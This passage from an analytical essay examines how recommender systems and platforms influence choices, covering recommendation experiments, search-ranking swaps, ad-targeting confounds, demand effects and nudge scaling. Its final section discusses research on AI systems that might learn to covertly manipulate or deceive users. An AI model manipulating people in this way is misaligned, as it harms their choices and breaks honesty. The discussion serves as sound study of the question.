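| Added by exposure | 1.1 points | 0.2 points |
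| Added by recommendation, beyond exposure | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |

(The paper's introduction describes the 1.8 points as the gain over control films, but its results table shows that it is the gain over exposure alone.)

Exposure accounts for almost half of the combined effect by one count and a tenth by the other. The stricter count is more convincing because the survey asked people to rate any listed film they had already seen, so it could produce new ratings without any new viewing.

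About 1,000 people were enough to estimate the effect of recommendation with a standard error of 0.2 points, because each person contributed many films. The drawback of this method is that the films compete for the same person's time. If someone watches a recommended film instead of a control film, the gap between the sets grows by two, even though that person has watched no more films than before. This problem is probably minor here, because people watched only about 1% of the films in the three sets.

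Aridor and colleagues conclude that recommendations work partly by giving people information. People were more likely to watch films that they expected to like and felt sure about. But on average, a recommendation had no detectable effect on how certain people were or on how close their expectations came to the site's prediction. It slightly reduced uncertainty, but only for people who had been very unsure. At the highest level of uncertainty, the estimated reduction was 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

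Viewing differed by about 3 percentage points between one end of that scale and the other. A reduction of 0.017 would therefore predict about 0.05 extra points of viewing, a tiny part of the 1.8 points that the recommendations added. The true change in beliefs may have been larger, because the researchers could measure it only for films that people hadn't watched. The people most convinced by a recommendation had probably watched the film already.

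Recommendation also differed from the survey in ways that have little to do with beliefs. A top pick linked to the film's trailer and synopsis, while the survey showed only a title and poster. Recommendation increased visits to a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a base of 1.2%, and exposure had no effect. Some of the gain may come from the convenience of the link. A later version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues, 2024), still concludes that information matters more than exposure, particularly for less experienced users. A more direct test would place films in the same row with and without the "top picks" heading and predicted ratings.

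The experiment can't measure the gain from profiling, because the films in all three sets had high predicted ratings for the user. A fourth set, of generally popular films, would have made this possible.

With so many possible comparisons, it helps to choose the important ones in advance. *The Value of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2021), the plan in the public trial registry, has separate hypotheses for exposure and recommendation. It is dated 11 May 2021, six weeks after the first users were due to join but more than five months before data collection was due to end.

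### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a company's power as the amount by which it could change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. For a set of users *U* and a set *F* of changes that the company could make, performative power is

P = max over f in F of the average over u in U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where *z(u)* is what user *u* does now, *z_f(u)* is what she would do after change *f*, and dist is the distance between them. If the researchers are interested in news, for example, *z* could be the minutes she spends watching it.

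The formula for performative power resembles the one for the untargeted effect, except that it uses distances, which are never negative. Suppose a change makes half of all users watch 10 more minutes of news and the other half 10 fewer. Its average effect is zero, but the company's performative power is at least 10 minutes. A company can therefore have a lot of performative power and still be unable to steer everyone in the same direction.

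The definition can also separate out the effect of profiling. If *F* contains only changes that are identical for every user, *P* is the company's power without profiles. Adding personalised changes to *F* can't reduce *P*, and any increase comes from profiling.

Hardt and colleagues prove that in a model of people who adapt to an algorithm, full personalisation gives a monopoly the greatest possible power. Suppose two people make videos of 8 and 12 minutes, and each would lengthen them by up to 5 minutes to get recommended. If the platform sets one minimum length for both, the most effective is 13 minutes, which adds 5 minutes to one person's videos and 1 to the other's, an average of 3. If it sets personal minimums of 13 and 17 minutes, each person adds 5. Competition reduces this power, and in one version of the model two companies with identical services have none, because people can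 switch.

Since *P* is a maximum, the effect of any change in *F* is a lower bound on it, so researchers can use the definition without finding the most powerful change. For example, swapping the top two items on a page is enough to establish a minimum for a platform's power, provided that what one user sees doesn't affect what others do.

### Swapping search results with a browser extension

In *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured such a lower bound for Google without Google's help. They built a browser extension that hid each page of search results for about 40 milliseconds while it rearranged the results at random. Over five months, 85 volunteers made 45,625 usable clicks, about 99% of them on Google and the rest on Bing.

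When the extension swapped Google's first two ordinary results, the click rate of the result Google had ranked first fell from 43% to 24%. Swapping the first and third results lowered it by 27 percentage points. The loss was greater on pages with a shopping box, which accounted for about 3% of clicks. On those pages, the lower position and the adverts and boxes above the results together reduced clicks on Google's first result by 66%.

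These figures are relevant to the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The researchers recruited their 85 participants personally or by email, and even thousands of clicks from such a small circle are weak evidence of how other people search. But the Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two positions, so the result probably isn't peculiar to these participants.

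Google may have personalised the original order of results, but the extension made the same swaps for everyone, so it measured an untargeted effect on clicks. A similar extension could test profiling by showing some participants the order Google gave someone else for the same query. The extension that moved hostile political posts up or down on X shows that this approach can also work on live social media feeds.

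Mendler-Dünner and colleagues randomised each search separately, which assumes that a swap in one search doesn't affect behaviour in the next. To make this plausible, they kept the changes small and ignored clicks from each person's first four days, when people might have been thinking about the study. The Commission had to stop an experiment on Bing after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results. Brief swaps may also overstate the effect of permanent ones. People click on the top result partly because it is usually good, and if Google kept putting worse pages there, they might learn to look further down.

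### Why adverts reach different people

Researchers can also reach people on a platform by buying adverts, but they lose control over who sees which advert. This problem is central to a dispute about psychological targeting. Matz and colleagues reported in 2017 that Facebook adverts worked better when they matched the audience's personality, for example when extroverts saw an advert written for extroverts.

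In *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected that the design made it difficult to draw causal conclusions. Facebook had not randomly assigned users to adverts, and the same person could see more than one version. Its algorithm is also designed to show each advert to the people most likely to respond.

Suppose keen clickers click on any advert 2% of the time and everyone else 1%. If keen clickers make up 60% of the people who see the matched advert and 40% of those who see the mismatched one, the click rates are 1.6% and 1.4%. The matched advert looks 14% more effective, even though matching had no effect on whether anyone clicked.

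In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues accept that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies but think they are unlikely to have produced these results. The reply is partly convincing, because if Facebook found keen clickers for every advert, matched and mismatched adverts would benefit equally. To create a false benefit from matching, Facebook would have to find better audiences for the matched adverts in several separate campaigns. That could still happen if matched adverts got more early clicks, which would give the algorithm more data to learn from. Facebook's own profiling would then inflate the apparent benefit of personality matching by an amount that can't be determined without random assignment.

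The A/B tests that platforms offer to advertisers don't separate influence from profiling. A platform may randomly assign which advert a user is eligible to see, but its algorithm still determines whether she sees it. *The A-B Test Deception* distinguishes these two steps and shows how each advert can end up being seen by a different mix of people. Comparing everyone eligible for each advert, including those who never saw it, would be fair, but the result would still include the effect of the platform's targeting. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) still advises advertisers to use these tests to predict which advert will do best on the same platform with the same settings.

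To measure the effect of matching itself, researchers have to control who sees what. In a pilot for *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, each of 565 participants saw five political adverts that targeted their personality and five that didn't. Researchers who still need a platform's adverts can assign them by geographical district. *Independently testing prosocial interventions*, a set of recommendations from 31 researchers, reports that some have done this.

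### Interference, dropout and consent

Even if researchers control delivery, people who watch a promoted film may talk about it to friends in other groups. Each viewing also counts towards the film's popularity, so the film may start to appear in the group that sees popular films. The site can prevent this second problem by fixing its lists before the experiment begins, much as Aridor and colleagues fixed each user's three sets.

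Researchers can limit the effect of conversations by assigning everyone in a town or circle of friends to the same group. This requires more people because friends tend to behave alike. If circles have 50 members and the correlation between members' choices is 0.02, the required sample roughly doubles (1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98). Detecting the 1-point gain from profiling would then take around 41,000 people per group.

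Dropout can create a difference where none exists. Suppose half the participants are keen viewers who choose the target 20% of the time, and half are casual viewers who choose it 10% of the time, so the average is 15% whichever recommendations they see. If random recommendations drive away half of the casual viewers, while everyone in the personalised group stays, the average among those who remain in the random group rises to 16.7%. The random recommendations would seem to work better than the personalised ones, by more than the 1-point gain the experiment was designed to detect.

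Researchers can avoid this bias by recording choices for everyone they assigned, including people who stop answering surveys, but this isn't always possible. In *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, the researchers had only aggregate data on the people who saw their adverts on Meta's platforms and answered the questions that followed. They acknowledge that the adverts may have made certain kinds of people more likely to answer.

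Dropout was less of a problem for the MovieLens comparison, because anyone who left removed films from all three sets at once. But its participants were a selected group. Of the 4,572 active users in the target sample, 1,452 enrolled and 1,006 (22%) entered the main analysis. The effects on the other 78% could be quite different.

Much of this selection arises because researchers have to ask for consent. A test of profiling needs consent because it uses personal histories, may show one person recommendations that reveal something about another, and puts a false label on some films. Researchers can say beforehand that the site will vary how it chooses and labels films, without saying who gets which version, and explain the false labels afterwards. Telling people more at the start could lead some of them to act as they think the researchers want. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues told participants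 the purpose of their study, but reduced the intrusion by recording the position of each click and not the search query or the website.

People who object to profiling are the least likely to join an experiment that requires it. The option of a feed without profiling matters most to them, because they would choose it if the law allowed them to, but a trial may provide the least evidence about them.

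## What can a small experiment tell us about the manipulative power of real platforms?

Few researchers can recruit 20,000 people per group, so claims about platforms often extrapolate from experiments with a few hundred. Agudo and Matute do this at the end of their paper, writing that if a simplistic algorithm can influence people without profiling them, the more sophisticated ones people encounter online every day "can surely exert a much stronger influence". They invite readers to imagine what Facebook's dating service could do.

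Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A simple algorithm that did not profile people changed how they rated strangers.
2. The algorithms on real platforms are more sophisticated.
3. More sophisticated algorithms have more influence.
4. Real platforms therefore have much more influence than the experiments found.

The experiments support the first statement, at least for badges on politicians. But in the argument, "influence" first means raising the rating of a face and later means affecting a vote or a relationship. The argument therefore also needs external validity, meaning that the results hold for people, settings and outcomes outside the experiment.

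### Sophisticated at what?

Real platforms are certainly better at prediction than an algorithm that predicted nothing. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) reproduces a simplified formula for scoring a social media post, where P is the estimated probability of each event:

Value = P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

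A system that uses this formula improves by predicting more accurately what people will do with a post. That doesn't make it better at getting them to vote for a particular candidate, because the formula doesn't include that goal. A company that pursues engagement could still technically steer users by adding a bonus for posts that favour one candidate. But the bonus could be the same for every user, so the influence would come from a very simple addition to the formula.

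The evidence that more sophisticated systems have more influence is mixed. In the contest to steer people between two options, a fixed schedule had about three-quarters of the effect of the best adaptive algorithm. Personalisation added less than 1 percentage point to the persuasive effect of language models. X's feed algorithm is far more sophisticated than a badge, but it moved political opinions by only 0.12 standard deviations in people who switched it on for seven weeks, compared with 0.56 for the badge on politicians. That comparison is loose, because opinions on real issues are harder to change than ratings of strangers, and nobody has shown that X was trying to change political opinions.

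The fake algorithm also had some advantages over real ones. It could call any face a 90% match, because participants would never date the person or be governed by the politician. The fake personality report had given them a reason to trust the algorithm. A real site that made up its recommendations would risk losing this trust, since users would eventually notice that the recommendations were bad.

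### Strangers without parties

Agudo and Matute left out party labels because a party is probably the strongest influence on a vote, and they worried that readers would attribute the results to the labels instead of the algorithm. They add that their algorithm probably couldn't persuade committed left-wing or right-wing voters to switch sides, which would probably take more personalised recommendations.

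This was a sensible way to test whether a badge has any effect, but it makes the size of the effect hard to extrapolate, because a badge can change only choices that were already close. Suppose a badge adds 0.7 points to a candidate's rating on a nine-point scale. It changes the choice of anyone who preferred the rival by less than 0.7 points. If the gap between voters' ratings of two strangers follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, the badge changes about 14% of votes.

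Now suppose the ballot shows the candidates' parties, and 90% of voters rate their own party's candidate several points higher. The badge still adds 0.7 points to a candidate's rating, but it can change the choices of only about 14% of the remaining 10%, or 1.4% of all voters, so its effect on votes falls by nine-tenths.

Ratings also differ from choices because people can give everyone a high rating. A voter has only one vote, and someone who sends a message on a dating site risks being ignored. The closest real-world test of the badge is an OkCupid experiment that falsely told users they were a 90% match. This raised the rate of first messages by 2.7 percentage points, though the sample may have been small.

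Many real choices resemble the experiment. People swipe through strangers on dating apps, and some local elections have little-known candidates and no party labels. The results are a better guide to these cases than to a presidential election.

### Did participants guess what the researchers wanted?

A demand effect occurs when people in an experiment work out what result the researchers hope for and help produce it. The badge made this easy because each participant saw four faces with a badge and four without, so anyone who wanted to help only had to rate the badged faces higher. In a typical survey experiment, each person sees only one version and has to guess what the others look like.

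Demand effects seem to be smaller than many researchers fear. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them beforehand what the study was about, in some cases stating the hypothesis. This did not change the results. Even paying people to respond as expected changed the results in only some of the experiments.

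A blog post, *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), discusses a less reassuring explanation from the political scientist Gaurav Sood. Participants in online surveys may be too inattentive to work out what researchers want, or to act on it. If so, we can learn little from the findings about more attentive people, such as volunteers who answer an invitation on Twitter because the topic interests them.

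de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, estimated how large the problem could be by creating demand deliberately. They told some participants that they expected high responses and others that they expected low ones. Across 11 standard tasks, this moved responses by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. When they asked outright for a high or low response as a favour, the average was 0.6, according to the World Bank's *More experimenter demand effects*.

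If the badge worked like the weaker hint, demand would account for about a quarter of its effect on ratings of politicians (0.13 out of 0.56), but more than half of its effect in dating (0.13 out of 0.21 to 0.24). The comparison is rough because the studies standardise their effects differently. An explicit request from a researcher could account for the whole effect in politics, but a badge is much less direct than such a request. A wish to please the researchers also doesn't easily explain why the badge had about twice the effect in politics as in dating.

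*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), a review, concludes that demand effects are likely to have a limited impact and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. Agudo and Matute's design lacked an important protection because participants could compare badged and unbadged faces. Demand effects probably exaggerated the badge's effect but are unlikely to account for all of it.

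### What happened to nudges at scale

Agudo and Matute expect the effect to be larger on a real platform than in their experiment. In the related field of nudge research, effects were much smaller in large trials than in academic ones. A nudge, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, changes how people see a choice without removing options or significantly changing their financial incentives, much as a badge or a high rank does. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudges from academic journals with 126 trials by two teams that work with American government agencies. The table combines their results with sample sizes from their 2020 working paper.

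| | Academic journals | Government teams |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in the target behaviour | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Relative increase | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Median number of people who got each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Median effect detectable with 80% power | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |

The small samples help to explain the large academic effects. If the true effect is 1.4 points, a typical academic study can find a significant increase only by overestimating it more than threefold. Non-significant results would partly offset these overestimates, but the working paper estimates that studies without a significant result were only a tenth as likely to appear in journals. In the published version, selective publication explains about 70% of the gap between the two groups of trials, and differences in the nudges themselves account for most of the rest. For example, the academic studies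 used more face-to-face contact, while the government teams relied mainly on letters and emails.

Selective publication is unlikely to have inflated the result for political badges very much, though luck could explain more of the smaller effects in dating. The badge's effect in the first political experiment was more than four times the size needed for statistical significance, and the fourth experiment found a similar effect with new photographs. Agudo and Matute also published the experiment in which repetition failed. It would therefore be a mistake to divide the badge's effect by six to predict its effect on a real platform.

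Only the effect of moving to a different setting applies to the badge. After correction for selective publication, the academic nudges still had an average effect of 3.2 points, more than twice that of the government ones. That estimate has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the true shrinkage could be larger or nonexistent. Both groups of trials measured whether people did something, so the comparison can't show how much more of an effect disappears between rating a candidate and voting.

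DellaVigna and Linos also asked 237 people, including academics and staff of nudge units, to predict the results. The median prediction for the government trials was 4 points, nearly three times the true figure. Nudge unit staff were much closer, with a median of 1.95 points. So people who know a field may still overestimate how well its methods work outside published studies, unless they have practical experience.

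### Canvassers and voters

Campaigns are a closer comparison for politics, since they try to win votes for a chosen candidate. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined the results of 40 US field experiments on letters, phone calls, visits and adverts. Positive numbers mean people moved towards the candidate or position the campaign supported.

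| Type of vote | Average effect (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured immediately | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

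The best estimate is that campaign contact in the last two months before a general election persuaded about one voter in 800. Kalla and Broockman added nine experiments with a canvassing organisation, and the average effect was again zero. They attribute this to competing messages and party labels, since most voters have heard both sides' arguments by election day, and those with a party seldom learn anything that would make them abandon it. Primaries and ballot measures don't put a party label beside each option, which leaves more room for persuasion. The paper describes the effects in both kinds of vote as clearly significant, but the confidence interval for primaries includes zero.

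Agudo and Matute's political experiments had no party labels or competing messages, so they resemble a primary between unknown candidates more than a general election. Agudo and Matute also measured ratings immediately, but in the campaign experiments, effects that appeared immediately after early contact were gone when researchers measured again closer to the election.

These findings don't apply straightforwardly to recommender systems. A canvasser usually has one conversation and openly supports a candidate, while a feed reaches people every day and may seem neutral. Only two of the estimates from the last two months of a campaign concern online adverts, and both are too imprecise to rule out effects of almost 4 percentage points. Kalla and Broockman's explanation also depends on voters hearing both sides. A platform that hid one side's posts could weaken this protection, although most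 people have other sources of news. People choosing whom to date also have no party label to guide them.

### Testing many ideas on many people

Agudo and Matute's second, stronger argument is that internet companies can test as many ideas as they like on millions of people until they find the most effective ones. A company can try a hundred different badges and show everyone the one that works best, without a sophisticated algorithm or a profile of anyone.

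The nudge trials give some idea of what testing could achieve. In DellaVigna and Linos's statistical model of the government trials, 78% come from a group with an average effect of 0.34 points and the other 22% from a group with an average of 5.1. An organisation that tried ten independent ideas from this mixture would have a 92% chance of including at least one from the more effective group. It could then drop the others, which is one reason DellaVigna and Linos think 1.4 points understates the potential of behavioural science. But the trials had different goals, and the larger effects may have come from easier goals rather than better nudges, so ten letters about one habit that is hard to change could all fail.

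Testing can also reveal whom to target. The canvassing organisation in Kalla and Broockman's study first ran large experiments to learn which voters changed their minds after a conversation, then focused on similar people. In a summary of the research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, past experience and intuition. The method seems to work only in some elections, and they warn that having a lot of data about voters isn't enough. The gain came from measuring how people responded to persuasion, which is different from predicting how they would vote or what they would click on. Platforms have the users and the data to run such experiments all the time.

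Small effects can matter when they reach many people, but not as automatically as Agudo and Matute suggest. They cite Facebook's experiment on 61 million users during the 2010 congressional elections, in which messages about voting drew roughly 60,000 extra people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their friends. They write that "such numbers can tilt the result of any democratic election". The combined 340,000 voters equal about 0.6% of the users in the experiment. Spread evenly over the 435 House districts, they add about 780 voters to each. If those voters split 52% to 48% between two parties, the leading party gains a net 31 votes per district, which would rarely change the result.

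A platform that wanted one party to win could remind only that party's supporters to vote. In the same example, this would give the party up to about 400 extra votes per district and its rival none. The advantage would be smaller in practice, because some of the reminded voters' friends would vote for the other side. A profile increases the platform's power more than tenfold in this case, because a reminder to the wrong person works against the platform's goal, but the profile would only need to include which party each user supports.

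A platform's ability to show someone the same face hundreds of times is a less certain advantage, because in Bornstein's review the mere-exposure effect was largest with fewer than ten exposures.

So a platform could quite possibly influence people more than the fake algorithm did, but the experiments with faces don't establish that it does. Whether it does depends on the choice, on what users already believe, and on whether the company tests for the outcome it wants.

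### When is influence manipulation?

Even a large influence isn't necessarily manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed how researchers and philosophers define the term. They were mainly interested in systems that might learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it. They identify four features that a definition could use:

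- Incentive: influencing the person increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: the system behaves as though it has planned its influence on the person to achieve some objective.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Harm: the person would have been better off without the influence.

Carroll and colleagues don't combine these features into a single definition. A system may have an incentive to manipulate people but never learn to do so, and an untrained system could manipulate them by accident. But they think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. This account of coercion is too broad, because a person who notices an irritating advert and ignores it is still free to choose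 what she likes.

The features give different results for a badge, a repeated photograph and a popularity ranking:

| | False compatibility badge | Repeated photograph | Accurate popularity ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes, if the site trains its system on sales of the promoted item | Same as for the badge | Yes, if the site trains its system on clicks |
| Intent | The operator's, unless the system learned to use badges | The operator's, unless the system learned to repeat photos | None in a simple sort by downloads |
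| Covertness | The badge is visible, but people don't know the number is false | People may notice the repetition but not its purpose | Low, if the site says how it orders the list |
| Harm | Likely, if the badge leads people to worse matches | Depends on whom they would have chosen otherwise | Possible, if people miss songs they would have preferred |

The badge is a clearer case of manipulation than the repetition, even though Agudo and Matute call the badge explicit and the repetition covert. Participants saw the badge but couldn't tell that its claim of compatibility was made up. Carroll and colleagues count deception as a kind of manipulation and define it as trying to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false. The false badge fits this definition. The same badge would be ordinary advice if a site's operators had calculated the match and believed the result.

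The deception in the experiment was the story about finding suitable candidates. Repeating a photograph does not give users false information about the person in it, so without that story it is hard to say whether repetition is covert enough to be manipulative. Users may not notice the repetition, or may notice it without knowing that familiarity tends to make people like things. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is unclear what kind of ignorance should count. Asking users whether the system influenced them is also unreliable, because the question itself may make them think it did.

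One way to identify intent is to ask whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Agudo and Matute's program would have shown each target face five times even if repetition made people like it less. A dating app that had learned to repeat faces because this produced more messages would stop if repetition no longer had that effect. The two systems could therefore show users the same sequence of photographs, even though only the app would have anything like an intent to influence them. The intent behind the experiment's fixed schedule belonged to the researchers.

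By the same test, a chart that sorts songs by downloads has no intent, because it would show the same order whatever effect it had on listeners. An accurate, clearly labelled chart is hard to call manipulative, even though the Music Lab experiments found that a ranked chart can determine which songs succeed. The inverted chart in the later experiment was deceptive. The strength of an influence therefore doesn't determine whether it is manipulative, and a false badge can be manipulative even if nobody believes it.

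Deciding whether any of the three is harmful requires comparing it with an alternative. Someone who follows the chart may miss a song she would have liked more, but whether she is worse off depends on what she would have heard otherwise. Carroll and colleagues list possible alternatives including random recommendations, a chronological order, a competitor's system and no platform at all. The answer could differ for each, and choosing between them is partly a value judgement.

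### Judging influence by what people want to want

Philosophers disagree about several of these features. Carroll and colleagues cite Susser and others, who define manipulation as intentionally and covertly exploiting weaknesses in someone's decision-making, and Baron, who thinks it is enough for a manipulator to pursue a goal while being reckless about the means. Brown proposes instead judging recommender systems by whether they help people to be authentic or prevent them from being so.

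Brown's account of authenticity has two parts. First, a person's actions should match the desires she endorses on reflection, an idea Brown takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and wishes she had become a painter falls short of this. Second, a person should understand herself well enough to know what she wants. Other people's recommendations can help with this, especially when they come with reasons.

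The three methods fare differently under this standard. A false badge is still objectionable because it misinforms a user about who suits her and may leave her with a mistaken idea of her own taste. But if repetition leads her to like a familiar face and she is happy with that attraction on reflection, it hasn't made her act against her own wishes, even if she never learns of the repetition. An accurate popularity chart could be worse. A user who wants to explore obscure music but keeps playing the hits at the top of the page is failing to do what she really wants, even though the site has hidden nothing.

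Brown's standard can identify problems that a test for covertness would miss, such as a feed that openly keeps people scrolling when they would rather stop. But a recommender might also change which desires people endorse. An app would pass Brown's test if a user had come to approve of spending four hours a day on it, even if the app had caused her to approve. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance, for example, how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and using their answers to choose recommendations. That would protect users against changes that happen after they answer, but a company that earns money from their time has a reason not to ask.
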